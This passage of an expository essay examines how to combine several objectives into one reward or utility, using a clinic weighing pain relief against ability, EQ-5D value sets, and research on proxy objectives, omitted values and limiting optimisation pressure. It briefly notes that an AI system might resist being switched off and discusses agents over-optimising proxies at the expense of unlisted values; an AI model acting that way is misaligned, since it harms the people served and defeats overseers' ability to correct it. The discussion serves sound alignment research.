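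This rules out most of the alternatives. Apart from trivial cases, such as when one objective is always the lowest, no reward of this kind can express a minimum, a strict order of priority, the goal of maximising one objective once another meets a threshold, or the number of thresholds a policy meets. Suppose an agent can give a patient one unit of relief or one unit of ability each day and is meant to raise the lower total. It should give whichever the patient has had less of so far, but a reward that depends only on today's state and action doesn't take those past totals into account.

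The result depends on what it means to express a task. Skalse and Abate point out that if the reward only has to make the desired policy score highest, it can express any task whose policy is a fixed choice of action for each state. They require the reward to rank imperfect policies correctly too, because agents in complex environments rarely find the best one. The result also assumes a fixed set of states. If the clinic added the running totals of relief and ability to the state, the agent could see which was lower, and this would remove much of the difficulty with the daily choice.

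Two ways of taking the minimum would still differ over risk. Suppose the clinic tosses a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10). Average relief and average ability are both 5, so an agent that maximises the lower of the two averages prefers the coin toss to a certain (4, 4). But every patient whose treatment is decided by the toss ends up with 0 on one measure. An agent that takes each patient's minimum and then averages gives the coin toss 0 and the certain plan 4. Skalse and Abate use the first method, which no expected utility can reproduce. The second uses an ordinary utility function, and most people designing care for one patient would probably want it.

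Skalse and Abate compare their theorem with the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem on combining several people's preferences. Harsanyi assumed that if two gambles give each person the same expected utility, the group should be indifferent between them, and he showed that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum. Applied to relief and ability, this assumption makes the coin toss exactly as good as a certain (5, 5), and every weighted sum gives the two equal value. Someone who thinks (5, 5) is better can reject the assumption and still combine the measures into one number, for instance with √x + √y, which is 4.47 for the certain outcome and averages 3.16 for the coin toss.

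Strict priority is harder to express as a formula. If any gain in relief, however small, outweighs every possible gain in ability, and both are measured on continuous scales, then no way of giving each outcome a single number ranks them all correctly. Each level of relief would need its own separate stretch of numbers to hold the levels of ability, and there are more levels of relief than separate stretches. In practice, clinics record pain in whole points, so relief also comes in whole points. If ability runs from 0 to 10, the formula 11x + y, where x is relief and y is ability, then reproduces strict priority exactly.

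Smith and colleagues object more broadly that nobody can reduce human values to a single function in a way beyond dispute, although SFELLA also ends by adding everything up. A patient might be unable to say whether a life with more relief is better than one with more ability, even after the first is slightly improved. Giving the two lives equal scores wouldn't represent this, since any improvement would break the tie. The clinic still has to choose a plan, but it could leave that choice to the patient or doctor instead of using a formula.

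Chen and colleagues take this approach, using the doctor's targets and limits to search for good plans without fixing the weights. They then narrow these plans down to a small, varied set from which the doctor picks. Across several kinds of problem, they report that five options captured over 99% of the utility available in the full set. In one real case of cervical cancer, the short list included a plan that was better all round than the recorded one, on the measures they used. The 99% was calculated with the same utility functions that guided the search, so it shows that five options are enough if those functions are right, but not whether doctors would agree with the functions.

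## Setting the weights

A weight is a trade-off rate between two stated changes, such as pain relief rising from 3 to 8 and ability to do daily activities rising from 6 to 8. If a clinic asks a patient only whether relief or ability is more important, he has to guess how large a change in each the clinic has in mind. If he answers that they are equally important, the clinic still doesn't have a weight.

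### Swing weighting

Decision analysts avoid this problem with swing weighting, in which they ask about the changes themselves. Suppose the available plans would leave the patient in the running example with relief between 3 and 8 and ability between 6 and 8.

1. The clinic describes the worst combination in these ranges, (3, 6).
2. It asks which measure he would rather raise to the top of its range, which means choosing between (8, 6) and (3, 8). He picks relief, and the clinic gives that swing 100 points.
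3. It asks how much the other swing is worth by comparison. He thinks it is worth 40% as much, so ability gets 40 points.
4. It divides each number by the total of 140. Relief gets a weight of 0.71 and ability 0.29, for use on scales that run from 0 to 1 over the stated ranges.
5. It checks the answer with a direct choice. Since 40% of the relief swing is 2 units, he should find (5, 6) and (3, 8) equally good.

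If he clearly prefers one of the two outcomes in the last step, he may have misjudged the points. Or the first few units of relief may be worth more to him than the later ones, in which case a straight-line scale for relief is wrong.

Relief has 2.5 times the weight of ability here, but the patient values one unit of relief as much as one unit of ability. Relief has 100 points spread over 5 units and ability has 40 points over 2, so each unit is worth 20 points. This fits the true value in the example, x + y. If the clinic had taken "equally important" to mean equal weights on the two scales, it would have scored (8, 6) and (3, 8) the same, although their true values are 14 and 11.

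The weights have to change whenever the ranges do. If a new exercise programme could raise ability to 10, the ability swing would double to 4 units and be worth 80 points. The weight on ability would rise from 0.29 to 0.44 without any change in what the patient cares about.

### Time trade-off and the EQ-5D

Health economists have worked out weights of this kind for whole countries. Their EQ-5D questionnaire covers mobility, self-care, usual activities (such as work, housework and leisure), pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the newer version, the EQ-5D-5L, patients rate each from 1 (no problems) to 5 (extreme problems or inability to do the activity). Someone with severe pain and no other problems has the profile 11141.

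A value set is a table of deductions that converts any profile into one score. As ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026) explains, full health scores 1 and a state equivalent to death scores 0. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on which treatments to fund, multiplies these scores by time in years to get quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). For example, four years at a score of 0.5 come to 2 QALYs.

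The deductions usually come from time trade-off interviews, which researchers have used for the EQ-5D-5L in over 30 countries, according to ISPOR's *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*. A participant imagines living for ten years in some state of health and then dying, and compares that life with a shorter one in full health. The length of the healthy life changes until the two seem about equally good. If ten years in the state seem as good as seven healthy years, the state scores 7/10, or 0.7.

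Some participants would give up all ten healthy years to avoid a state, which means they think it is no better than being dead. The interview then adds ten healthy years to the start of both lives. If a participant judges ten healthy years followed by ten in the bad state to be only as good as five healthy years, the score is (5 − 10)/10, or −0.5. The lowest possible score is −1, for participants who think dying now would be at least as good as living all twenty years.

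Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Valuing health-related quality of life*, report interviews with 996 randomly selected adults in England. Each participant did ten time trade-offs, and also chose the better of two health states seven times, with no mention of how long the states would last. Devlin and colleagues left out 84 people whose answers were implausible, such as those who gave all ten states the same value. They then combined both kinds of answer in one statistical model, which produced these deductions:

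| | Slight | Moderate | Severe | Extreme or unable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 0.058 | 0.076 | 0.207 | 0.274 |
| Self-care | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.164 | 0.203 |
| Usual activities | 0.050 | 0.063 | 0.162 | 0.184 |
| Pain or discomfort | 0.063 | 0.084 | 0.276 | 0.335 |
| Anxiety or depression | 0.078 | 0.104 | 0.285 | 0.289 |

The values in the last column work like swing weights for the full range from no problems to the worst level, and pain has the largest. But slight anxiety has a larger deduction than slight pain, so even in this table, which problem matters most depends on the range. More than half of the deduction for extreme pain comes from the step from moderate to severe.

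Suppose the patient in the running example has severe pain, slight problems with mobility, usual activities and anxiety, and no trouble with self-care. His profile is 21242, and his score is

1 − (0.058 + 0 + 0.050 + 0.276 + 0.078) = 0.538

A heavy dose of painkillers reduces his pain to slight. It also leaves him with moderate problems with mobility, slight problems with self-care and severe problems with his usual activities, while his anxiety stays the same. His profile is now 32422, and his score is

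1 − (0.076 + 0.050 + 0.162 + 0.063 + 0.078) = 0.571

By these weights he is slightly better off. Even if he could no longer do his usual activities at all, that loss alone would not outweigh the pain relief, because going from severe to slight pain adds 0.213, while going from slight problems with usual activities to being unable to do them subtracts only 0.134. A man who cares most about his garden might well disagree, but the weights are based on the answers of people across England rather than his own.

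There are also doubts about how well Devlin and colleagues' EQ-5D-5L value set reflects the preferences of the people surveyed. Devlin and colleagues found that the share of states participants rated worse than death varied with the interviewer, and that answers clustered at 1, 0.5 and 0. NICE never recommended the value set, because an independent check raised concerns about the data and the modelling. NICE says in its *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) that it asked for a new study with stricter quality control.

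### The 2026 UK value set and the weight on pain

*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) bases its values on time trade-off interviews with 1,200 people from all four nations of the UK, who valued 102 health states between them. *EQ-5D population norms for England* reports that NICE has required the new set for its standard analyses of adult health since 27 August 2026.

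*Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, a commentary from the health economics research organisation OHE, reports that pain or discomfort is still the biggest concern overall. Compared with the UK value set from the 1990s, anxiety and usual activities now have more relative weight, and mobility and self-care have less. OHE warns that these changes are hard to interpret because the old set was for a version of the questionnaire with only three levels for each problem, and the interview methods differed. The public's views may therefore have changed less than the weights did.

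Although pain still has the largest weight, treatments that relieve it may now count for less relative to treatments that prolong life. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Alava and Wailoo, 2026) found that most scores are higher under the new set and closer together, with the largest rises among the worst states. Suppose one state's score rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and a better state's from 0.7 to 0.75. An extra year of life in the worse state now gains 0.5 QALYs instead of 0.4, but moving a patient from the worse state to the better one gains 0.25 QALYs a year instead of 0.3.

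Biz and colleagues used the new scores to recalculate the QALYs gained in 39 past NICE decisions. The gains rose by 12.5% on average for 17 cancer treatments. They fell by 37.5% in 11 decisions on other conditions, such as migraine, where the treatment did not prolong life.

NICE cautions that 11 decisions are a small sample and does not expect a significant effect on patients' access to such treatments. But Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, writes that the drug industry association's review of 71 appraisals found that patients could lose access to some medicines or have more restricted access.

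### Healthy respondents and additive scores

A common objection to time trade-off is that healthy people have to imagine being ill. Someone who has never had severe pain for more than a day may not realise how it wears people down over ten years, or how far they learn to live with it. But more than half of the participants in England reported a problem on at least one part of the questionnaire, and a third had experienced serious illness. This answers only part of the objection, since few serious illnesses involve years of severe pain.

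Defenders of the method also say that the public should set the weights because it pays for the health service and may need to use it. This is a good reason to use the public's weights to divide a public budget, but a much weaker one for using them to choose one patient's care, because the clinic can ask that patient about his own trade-offs.

Even the public's weights depend on the question. In time trade-off, people consider their own health, and the new value set tends to favour treatments that extend life. OHE reports that when researchers ask how the health service should spend its money on people near the end of life, many prefer improving the quality of life to extending it. The two findings are compatible because people may want one thing for themselves and another for the health service.

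Another objection is that the score simply adds up the deductions. Severe pain lowers the score by 0.276 whether the patient is otherwise well or can't get out of bed. A bedridden patient might mind the pain less because it no longer keeps him from anything, or more because he has nothing to distract him from it.

The main defence of the additive table is practical. The table has 20 deductions, and a separate adjustment for every combination of two problems would add 160 more. Researchers can ask about only a small share of the 3,125 possible states. Devlin and colleagues tested some models in which problems interact, but published an additive set.

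The old UK set included a simple interaction. It subtracted an extra 0.269 once if the patient had any extreme problem, so extreme pain lowered the score much more when it was the only extreme problem than when there was another. The adjustment applied to 211 of the 243 possible states, and Biz and colleagues note that all but one of those states scored below 0.5. Devlin and colleagues cite the criticism that the adjustment stretched the scale. If the treatments being compared produce only a few combinations of problems, it may be easier to ask people about those combinations directly.

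### Weights for many aspects of well-being

The EQ-5D covers only health. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues extended the approach to well-being as a whole in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014). They asked roughly 4,600 people in the United States to choose between pairs of bundles of different aspects of life.

They used the choices to estimate relative marginal utilities, which measure how much a small improvement in one aspect is worth compared with a small improvement in another. The basic idea resembles the last step of swing weighting. If people are evenly split between one extra point of health and two extra points of some other aspect, a point of health is worth about twice as much to them as a point of the other aspect. An index can then be the sum of the changes in a person's ratings, each multiplied by its weight.

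The weights were high for family, health, security, values, freedom, happiness and life satisfaction. This fits the group's 2012 finding that questions about happiness and life satisfaction miss some of what people care about.

The index could count some things twice, however, because a person's life satisfaction probably already reflects how their family is doing. The choices were also hypothetical, like those in the 2012 study.

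Marginal utilities also describe only small changes from where people are now. Someone with good health but little freedom may want more freedom most, but no longer want it most after ten years of policies that increase freedom and worsen health. Anyone who makes large changes to raise the index would therefore need to repeat the survey as conditions change.

### The severity and duration of pain

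A formula that adds up pain over time also needs a trade-off rate between the pain's severity and its duration. QALYs assume that a problem that lasts twice as long is twice as bad. With the deductions for England, a year of extreme pain is as bad as 4.0 years of moderate pain or 5.3 years of slight pain. The interviews do not test the assumption about time, because participants always considered ten years in each state. A pain that someone could put up with for a week might be unbearable by the tenth year, or the person might have got used to it.

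If one adds up pain across people, these rates oddly imply that a year of extreme pain for one person is as bad as one day of slight pain for each of about 1,940 people. Many would say the year of extreme pain is far worse, and some hold that no amount of slight pain could be as bad.

The interviews in England provide weak evidence for this stronger view. In 4% of the time trade-offs, participants gave the lowest possible score, so ten healthy years were not enough to make up for ten years in the bad state. But the interviewers didn't offer more than ten healthy years, and some of these participants might have accepted thirty. Most of the states also combined pain with other problems.

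One argument for the stronger view is that extreme pain can occupy a person's mind so fully that nothing else in life seems worth having, whereas mild pain never does this, however long it lasts. The view also prevents the small discomforts of a huge crowd from outweighing one person's agony.

The best-known argument against the view that no amount of mild pain can be worse than an hour of extreme pain proceeds in small steps. Pain at 9.9 out of 10 for ten hours seems worse than pain at 10 for one hour, and pain at 9.8 for a hundred hours seems worse still. After 90 such steps, the pain is at 1 and lasts for 10⁹⁰ hours. If each step makes things worse, then that much mild pain is worse than the hour of extreme pain. Someone who rejects this conclusion has to reject at least one of the steps or deny that "worse than" is transitive, which is incompatible with using a utility function.

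Defenders can reply that there is a break somewhere on the scale, perhaps where a person can no longer think about anything except the pain, even if nobody can say exactly where it is. They can also say that our intuitions about 10⁹⁰ hours, vastly longer than the age of the universe, are very weak evidence.

The view is harder to defend when outcomes are uncertain. An agent that held it and maximised expected utility would accept any amount of mild pain for everyone to reduce one person's chance of extreme pain by one in a billion. Hardly anyone lives like this, since people drive to the shop for headache tablets even though they could have a terrible accident on the way.

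One possible compromise lets mild pain add less and less to the total as it accumulates, up to some ceiling. But once the total is close to the ceiling, relieving one more patient's mild pain counts for almost nothing, even if he hurts as much as the first patient.

A clinic weighs pain that lasts for days or years, so a high but finite exchange rate between extreme and mild pain is probably enough. If it treats an hour of extreme pain as equal to 1,000 hours of mild pain, it will accept up to about six weeks of mild pain to prevent that hour. It will still treat mild pain when the treatment carries only a tiny risk of something worse.

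### How exact the weights must be

The rates of 5.3 and 1,000 are very far apart, which would be less worrying if rough weights gave acceptable results. Armstrong argues that they sometimes do. He imagines an AI that maximises a mixture of two utility functions:

U(q) = q × preference satisfaction + (1 − q) × pleasure

Armstrong claims that any q from 5% to 95% gives an adequate outcome. At 5%, people are generally happy, and the AI follows their preferences where these don't make them unhappy. At 95%, people get whatever they prefer unless it would make them utterly miserable. These are very different futures, but he thinks neither is a disaster, and that few people would risk the survival of the universe to change q within this range.

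The ends of the range are more dangerous. If q is 0, people are happy but their preferences count for nothing, and if q is 100%, they might get everything they prefer and always be miserable. Most people's preferences include being happy, which gives some protection, but Armstrong points out that someone with depression may be miserable and still unwilling to choose otherwise. He also notes that the problem arises only if there is a trade-off between happiness and preferences. If a pill could make people happy while they went on pursuing all their preferences, the AI could maximise both.

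One reader of his argument asks why 5% isn't already too close to 0. The reader imagines that moving q from 100% to 5% halves preference satisfaction, which turns out to be all that matters, and compares this loss to a 50% risk of existential catastrophe.

Armstrong replies that no value of q is the true one, because human preferences are partly undefined and contradict each other. People seem to mind losing something they care about much more than they enjoy gaining it, so giving each preference some influence on the outcome is what matters. He admits the argument is handwavy and says a smooth version of the minimum might work better than a weighted mixture.

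Whether 5% is enough depends heavily on the frontier. Suppose preference satisfaction, p, and pleasure, h, each run from 0 to 10, and an outcome is adequate if both are at least 2. The table gives outcomes as (p, h). The last column replaces p and h in the formula with their logarithms.

| Frontier | Outcome at q = 5% | Outcome at q = 20% | Adequate values of q | Adequate values of q with logarithms |
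|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, p + h = 10 | (0, 10) | (0, 10) | None, except by luck at 50% | 20% to 80% |
| Quarter-circle, p² + h² = 100 | (0.53, 9.99) | (2.43, 9.70) | 17% to 83% | 4% to 96% |
| More sharply rounded, p⁴ + h⁴ = 10,000 | (3.73, 9.95) | (6.07, 9.64) | 0.8% to 99.2% | 0.2% to 99.8% |

By this standard, Armstrong's claim is right for the sharply rounded frontier and wrong for the other two. On a straight frontier, maximizing the weighted sum leads to a corner at 5%, just as it does at 0. The reader's worry also looks too mild, because moving q from 100% to 5% cuts preference satisfaction by about 95% on the quarter-circle and by 63% even on the sharply rounded frontier.

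With logarithms, the claim holds on the quarter-circle as well. This supports Armstrong's suggestion that a different formula might work better than the mixture.

The range from 5% to 95% also depends on the units of p and h, as any weight in a weighted sum does. If the designer multiplied the preference scale by 19, setting q to 5% would have the same effect as setting it to 50% did before.

### A sensitivity check

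A clinic with a short list of plans can check by hand how much its weights matter. It estimates the relief and ability each plan would produce, then scores the plans with the weight on relief, w, set to its best guess and to the lowest and highest values it finds plausible. Here the best guess is 0.5 and the plausible range is 0.3 to 0.7.

| Plan | Outcome (relief, ability) | Score at w = 0.3 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.7 |
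|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 4) | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| B | (7, 7) | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C | (4, 9) | 7.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

The best plan changes within the range, so the clinic finds the weights at which two plans tie. Moving from B to A gains 2 units of relief and loses 3 of ability, so A and B tie when 2w = 3(1 − w), at w = 0.6. The same method gives a tie between B and C at w = 0.4. Plan B is best between these values.

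The clinic can now ask the patient about the trades themselves. Would he give up 3 units of ability, going from 7 to 4, to raise his relief from 7 to 9? Would he give up 3 units of relief to raise his ability from 7 to 9? If he says no to both, B is the best plan for him, so the clinic doesn't need to know his exact weights.

If he can't decide, the clinic can compare how far each choice could fall short of the best one. B falls short by at most 0.5 anywhere in the plausible range, while A or C could fall short by 2. The clinic should also try a different formula. If it multiplies relief by ability, B again comes first, with 49 against 36 for each of the others.

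The EQ-5D comparison between severe pain and heavy painkillers does worse on a check like this. The painkillers scored only 0.033 higher, and raising all the deductions for usual activities by 30% would reverse the result. A change of that size is plausible. When Devlin and colleagues gave each kind of problem a single weight, usual activities had 16% of the total weight in the time trade-offs but only 13% in the choices between pairs of states, although the same people answered both. The clinic should describe the two lives to the patient and ask which he would prefer.

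## Allowing for values the formula leaves out

Suppose the clinic has set its weights on relief and ability with great care, but the patient also cares about contact with friends, z, which nobody listed. All three draw on the same resources:

x² + y² + z² ≤ 100

If the true value is x + y + z, the best achievable outcome has about 5.77 of each and is worth 17.32. An agent that maximises x + y ends at (7.07, 7.07, 0), which is worth 14.14, so a patient who started at (5, 5, 6), worth 16, ends up worse off. Changing the weights on relief and ability would not help, because the agent would still leave him with no contact with friends, and no outcome without that contact is worth more than 14.14.

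The clinic could add friends to the formula once somebody thought of them. It is harder to allow for things the clinic suspects it has left out but can't name or measure. To do so, the clinic can include its uncertainty in the formula, forbid the agent to change what the formula omits, revise the formula as the patient's situation changes, or have the agent optimize the formula less aggressively.

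### Putting the uncertainty into the function

Armstrong's essay *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* argues that ordinary maximisation can work well if the designer puts everything he knows into the function, including the fact that there are values he can't identify. Its example has 1,005 variables, which all start at 0 and cannot go lower. The agent knows 5 that people care about. People also care about 100 of the other 1,000, but the agent doesn't know which. It has a budget of 1,000, and spending some amount on a variable sets it to the square root of that amount.

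An agent that maximises the mean of the five known variables spends 200 on each. This raises each of them to about 14.1 and leaves everything else at 0.

The agent now maximises the expected mean of all 105 variables that matter. Each of the 1,000 candidates has a 1 in 10 chance of mattering, so it gets a tenth of the weight of a known variable. With square-root returns, the best level for a variable is proportional to its weight. Each known variable reaches about 8.2 and each candidate about 0.8, and the candidates together take two-thirds of the budget.

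Armstrong is still not satisfied, because he thinks human value is fragile and losing one important part of it could be very bad, however much there is of the rest. He therefore tries the expected minimum of the 105 variables. The agent can't tell which candidates it can safely neglect, so it raises all 1,005 variables to about 1.0.

| What the agent maximises | Each known variable | Each candidate | Mean of the 105 that matter | Lowest of the 105 |
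|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 5 known | 14.1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Expected mean of the 105 | 8.2 | 0.8 | 1.17 | 0.8 |
| Expected minimum of the 105 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Protecting the minimum raises the lowest variable only from 0.8 to 1.0, while the five things people certainly care about fall from 8.2 to 1.0. Only someone who believes very firmly that value is fragile would accept that trade.

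An agent maximizing the expected mean spends on the candidates only because returns diminish. If each unit of spending always produced the same improvement, the agent would put the whole budget into the five known variables, since a unit spent there is ten times as likely to do any good.

Armstrong then makes between 1 and 99 of the candidates "stiff", meaning they need 40 times as much investment to reach the same level. An agent that maximises the expected mean raises each stiff variable to only about 0.02. If the agent maximises the expected minimum instead, Armstrong reports that it mostly neglects the stiff variables while there are few of them, since there is a chance that none of them matters. Once there are 40, at least one almost certainly matters, and the agent raises all the variables equally.

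His results seem to assume a higher cost than the 40 times he states. At 40 times, raising a single stiff variable along with the rest lowers the common level only from 1.00 to 0.98, while neglecting it brings a 1 in 10 chance of a minimum of 0, so the agent should protect it. The pattern he reports fits a cost of about 1,600 times (40 squared). Even at 40 times, the loss grows with the number of stiff variables. Protecting 99 of them lowers the common level to 0.45 and takes about four-fifths of the budget, although only about ten of them matter.

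The patient's clinic could use the same method if it thought there was an even chance that he cares about contact with friends. Maximising x + y + 0.5z leads to (6.67, 6.67, 3.33). If he does care, this is worth 16.67 instead of 14.14. If he doesn't, it is worth 13.33, a loss of 0.81. The possible loss is small compared with the possible gain, but the clinic can use this method only for things it has thought of.

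Armstrong's example comes with a list of 1,000 candidate variables, but he acknowledges that he doesn't know how to produce such a list for real human values. He suggests looking for candidates by studying how human minds work. He also notes that people might want less of a variable instead of more. If wanting more and wanting less are equally likely and would matter equally, the expected gains and losses from changing the variable cancel out, and the agent has no reason to leave it alone.

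Even known objections can be hard to write as a function. Armstrong has criticised coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to give an AI the goals people would have if they knew more and had thought longer. He can't see how to turn his criticisms into a compact utility function, and he expects other people would think of further criticisms.

Readers of the essay also warn that an agent's actions may have perverse effects on a variable known to be important, or that the relationships between variables may change once the agent starts optimising. Armstrong replies that an agent will act more cautiously if it expects such changes and its utility function includes them. He concedes that his model doesn't deal with adversaries or with values that change over time. Another reader suspects that real values involve far too many variables for anyone to do the calculation. The calculation is easy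 in the example because the agent can't tell most of the candidate variables apart, whereas real ones would differ in cost and likelihood and would affect one another.

### Holding the omitted features fixed

A clinic that can't list the omitted features might still tell the agent to leave them unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this with a proxy that computes true utility with every omitted feature held at its starting value. By their Proposition 2, the proxy equals the true utility as long as the agent doesn't change those features, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility.

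In the two-feature example, an agent that pursues relief and must hold ability fixed takes the patient from (3, 8) to (6, 8), an outcome worth 14, only 0.14 below the best. The agent can do nothing for a patient at (8, 6), who is already on the frontier. The rule makes nobody worse off, but if a patient's ability is low at the start, it stays low. A patient at (1, 0) gets to (10, 0) and remains unable to do anything he cares about, though he could have reached an outcome worth 14.14.

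Taken literally, the requirement to keep omitted features fixed also forbids improving them. Less pain often lets people do more, and an agent that had to keep ability at exactly 8 would have to prevent this. A better requirement would be only that omitted features do not fall. The guarantee would still hold, because true utility rises with every feature.

Neth objects that it is difficult or impossible to hold features constant if nobody can measure them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also expect the idea to be hard to implement when the features are numerous and unknown. Some of the research they cite instead proposes limiting how much an AI changes the world as a whole. In 2017, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed that an AI's utility function include a large penalty for making the world differ from how it would have been without the AI. This needs no list of what people value, but it discourages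 good changes along with bad ones. For example, it could discourage successful treatment of chronic pain, which may change almost every part of a patient's day.

A clinic can sometimes protect things it doesn't measure by keeping the agent away from the resources they depend on. For example, if the agent can't schedule treatment at weekends, the patient keeps that time for whatever he does then, including things he has never mentioned. This wouldn't help if a drug left him too tired to do them.

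### Revising the proxy

The features most in need of attention change as an agent works. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this need by a feature's sensitivity, which is the true utility gained from a small increase in the feature, divided by the resources the increase uses:

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here U is true utility, C is cost and sᵢ is the feature. With a true value of x + y and a cost of x² + y², the sensitivity of relief is 1/(2x) and that of ability is 1/(2y). At (3, 8) these are 0.167 and 0.063, so resources do about 2.7 times as much good if they go to relief. At (9, 4.36) they do about twice as much good if they go to ability. The two sensitivities are equal at (7.07, 7.07), which is the best achievable outcome.

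This suggests pursuing whichever features have the highest sensitivity now and changing the proxy when others overtake them. But even in a short time, an agent can do great damage by giving up a huge amount of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in the proxy. By Proposition 3, if the agent might behave like this, the human can be sure of avoiding a loss only by switching it off at once, which guarantees a gain of 0.

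Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, one that changes no feature more than it has to in order to reach its proxy score. Going from (3, 8) to (4, 0) would be inefficient, because (4, 8) gives the same relief and leaves ability unchanged.

Their Theorem 3 covers a proxy that can include only J features and includes the J with the highest sensitivities. Within some distance of the starting state, every efficient move that raises this proxy also raises true utility. An efficient agent reduces an omitted feature only to free resources for an included one, and near the starting state those resources add more to true utility when used on the included feature. Further away, the sensitivities may rank differently, so the result may not hold.

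True utility keeps rising if the human keeps updating the list and the agent moves slowly enough to stay within the safe distance between updates (Proposition 4). An agent that took the patient from (6, 8) to (10, 0) between two appointments would be moving too fast. The human must also remain able to change the proxy.

The guarantee no longer holds once the J + 1 most sensitive features are tied. With two features and a proxy that lists one, the tie is the best outcome, but with three features the tie can occur before the best outcome is reached. At (4, 4, 8.25), relief and ability are equally neglected, and an agent told to raise relief might take the resources from ability, which would not help. The patient could be stuck at a value of 16.25 instead of 17.32.

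Combining both remedies avoids this. At each update, the proxy includes the most and the least sensitive features, and the agent holds all the others fixed. By Proposition 5, this process converges to the best achievable outcome. The table follows a patient who starts with plenty of contact with friends but little relief, assuming that the agent finishes each trade before the next update.

| Features in the proxy | Relief | Ability | Friends | True value |
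|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 8.94 | 14.94 |
| Relief and friends | 6.48 | 4 | 6.48 | 16.96 |
| Ability and friends | 6.48 | 5.39 | 5.39 | 17.25 |
| Relief and friends | 5.96 | 5.39 | 5.96 | 17.30 |

Neth argues that these results assume away the problem. Any feature may have to enter the proxy at some point, so every feature must be measurable. Calculating a sensitivity also requires measuring true utility, and anyone who could measure both the features and true utility would have little need for a proxy. The combined method must also hold unlisted features constant. All these results assume Compactness, which rules out any utility function with a lower limit.

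These objections are convincing against the exact method, but a rough version needs much less information. The clinic only has to know which feature most deserves extra resources now. A patient can often answer "What should we work on next?" even if nobody has a scale for friendship, and he may name something nobody had listed. He only has to answer at each appointment, while an agent needs a score for every option it considers. The rough version fails for losses he doesn't notice, such as a gradual decline in strength, and the clinic still has to find a measurable proxy for whatever he names.

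Marklund and colleagues also recommend continually updating the agent's objective. The designer can give feedback while watching the agent, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it may learn from the environment itself what the designer wants. But their theorems cover only objectives fixed in advance, and they leave for future work the question of when updating would avert catastrophe.

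### Arguments for optimising less

For objectives fixed in advance, Marklund and colleagues calculate a minimum amount of information that a proxy must contain about the designer's preferences if a highly capable agent is to pursue it safely. They rate outcomes from −1 to 1 and call performance catastrophic if its expected value falls below a threshold V. Under their assumptions, avoiding catastrophe requires at least

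(1/p) × D(V, v)

bits of information. Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. The value v is slightly above what one would expect from an agent with an arbitrary goal. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are, in this case V and v. It grows as v approaches 0.

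The factor 1/p is roughly the number of good outcomes the proxy has to identify. If each has a one in a million chance of being attainable, that number is about a million.

Marklund and colleagues apply this to an agent that maintains a company's software, where an outcome is a whole history of future requests, data and test results. They suggest specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the proxy might need millions or billions of outcomes.

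The total depends heavily on how rare good outcomes are. With V at 0.5 and v at 0.01, D is only about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the minimum is then 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is far more than anyone could supply by answering questions but not a large computer file. The minimum reaches terabytes for each outcome only if good outcomes are vastly rarer than that among those an agent with an arbitrary goal would produce. They may be that rare when an outcome is the state of the whole world, but not when a clinic scores relief and ability in whole numbers from 0 to 10, since it could rate all 121 combinations by hand. The clinic's difficulty is that those two scores leave out everything else about the patient's life.

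Marklund and colleagues' other remedy is to limit the agent's capability. In their model, the agent chooses how likely it is to follow each policy. It maximises λ times the expected proxy score, minus a penalty for departing from a harmless baseline, where λ is the optimisation pressure. When λ is close to 0 the agent stays near the baseline, and when it is very large the penalty hardly matters. Their result, Goldilocks' Law, is that some proxy does good under some limited pressure. In practice, developers can limit the pressure by keeping a system close to an earlier version of itself or stopping its training early. Marklund and colleagues add that either method also limits how much good the system can do.

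Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They argue that a trained AI system would not fully satisfy even a perfectly specified objective, because its data, size and training are limited. The objective is also only a proxy for what the developer wants, which adds further error. Whether the combined error is harmless or disastrous under optimisation pressure depends on its distribution, which nobody can work out without writing down the true goal. Since nobody can predict where optimisation will start to do harm, they want a principled limit on it, either by stopping early with a safety margin or by restricting the size of the model.

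They regard serious harm as a plausible default, because the error can grow in any of the many directions that the proxy leaves open. This is a reason for concern, but the theorems they rely on cover particular families of distributions, some of which give benign results. Their argument also makes the limit hard to set, because nobody can tell whether a margin is wide enough without knowing where harm begins. Someone who accepts the argument needs another basis for a limit, such as staying close to what people have already tried.

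### Stopping and satisficing

Neth calls one approach chill optimization. The clinic makes the best proxy it can, pursues it until the true value starts to fall, then stops and looks for a better proxy. The clinic needs to know only whether the true value is rising or falling. The approach isn't guaranteed to improve anything, because the true value may fall from the first step.

A delay in noticing can be harmful. Suppose the clinic pursues relief and notices a problem only when the patient's true value has dropped by 1 from its peak of 14.14. By then relief has risen to about 9.2 and ability has fallen from 7.07 to about 4.0. Someone also has to be able to stop the agent. An institution may have legal reasons to carry on, and an AI system might resist being switched off. Neth thinks this problem is arguably easier to solve than constructing the best proxy for every state.

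A satisficer searches until it finds an option that scores above a level set in advance, called its aspiration, and then stops. In the model that *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) calls policy satisficing, an agent tries actions at random as long as none has an average reward above the aspiration. Once at least one does, it takes the action with the best average so far.

If the aspiration for relief is 6, then (6, 8) meets it, but so do (6, 0) and (10, 0). The rule doesn't favour any of them, so the result depends on the order in which the agent considers its options. A satisficer that starts from the patient's present care and considers small changes first will probably do little harm, while one that starts with the strongest drugs may stop at heavy sedation.

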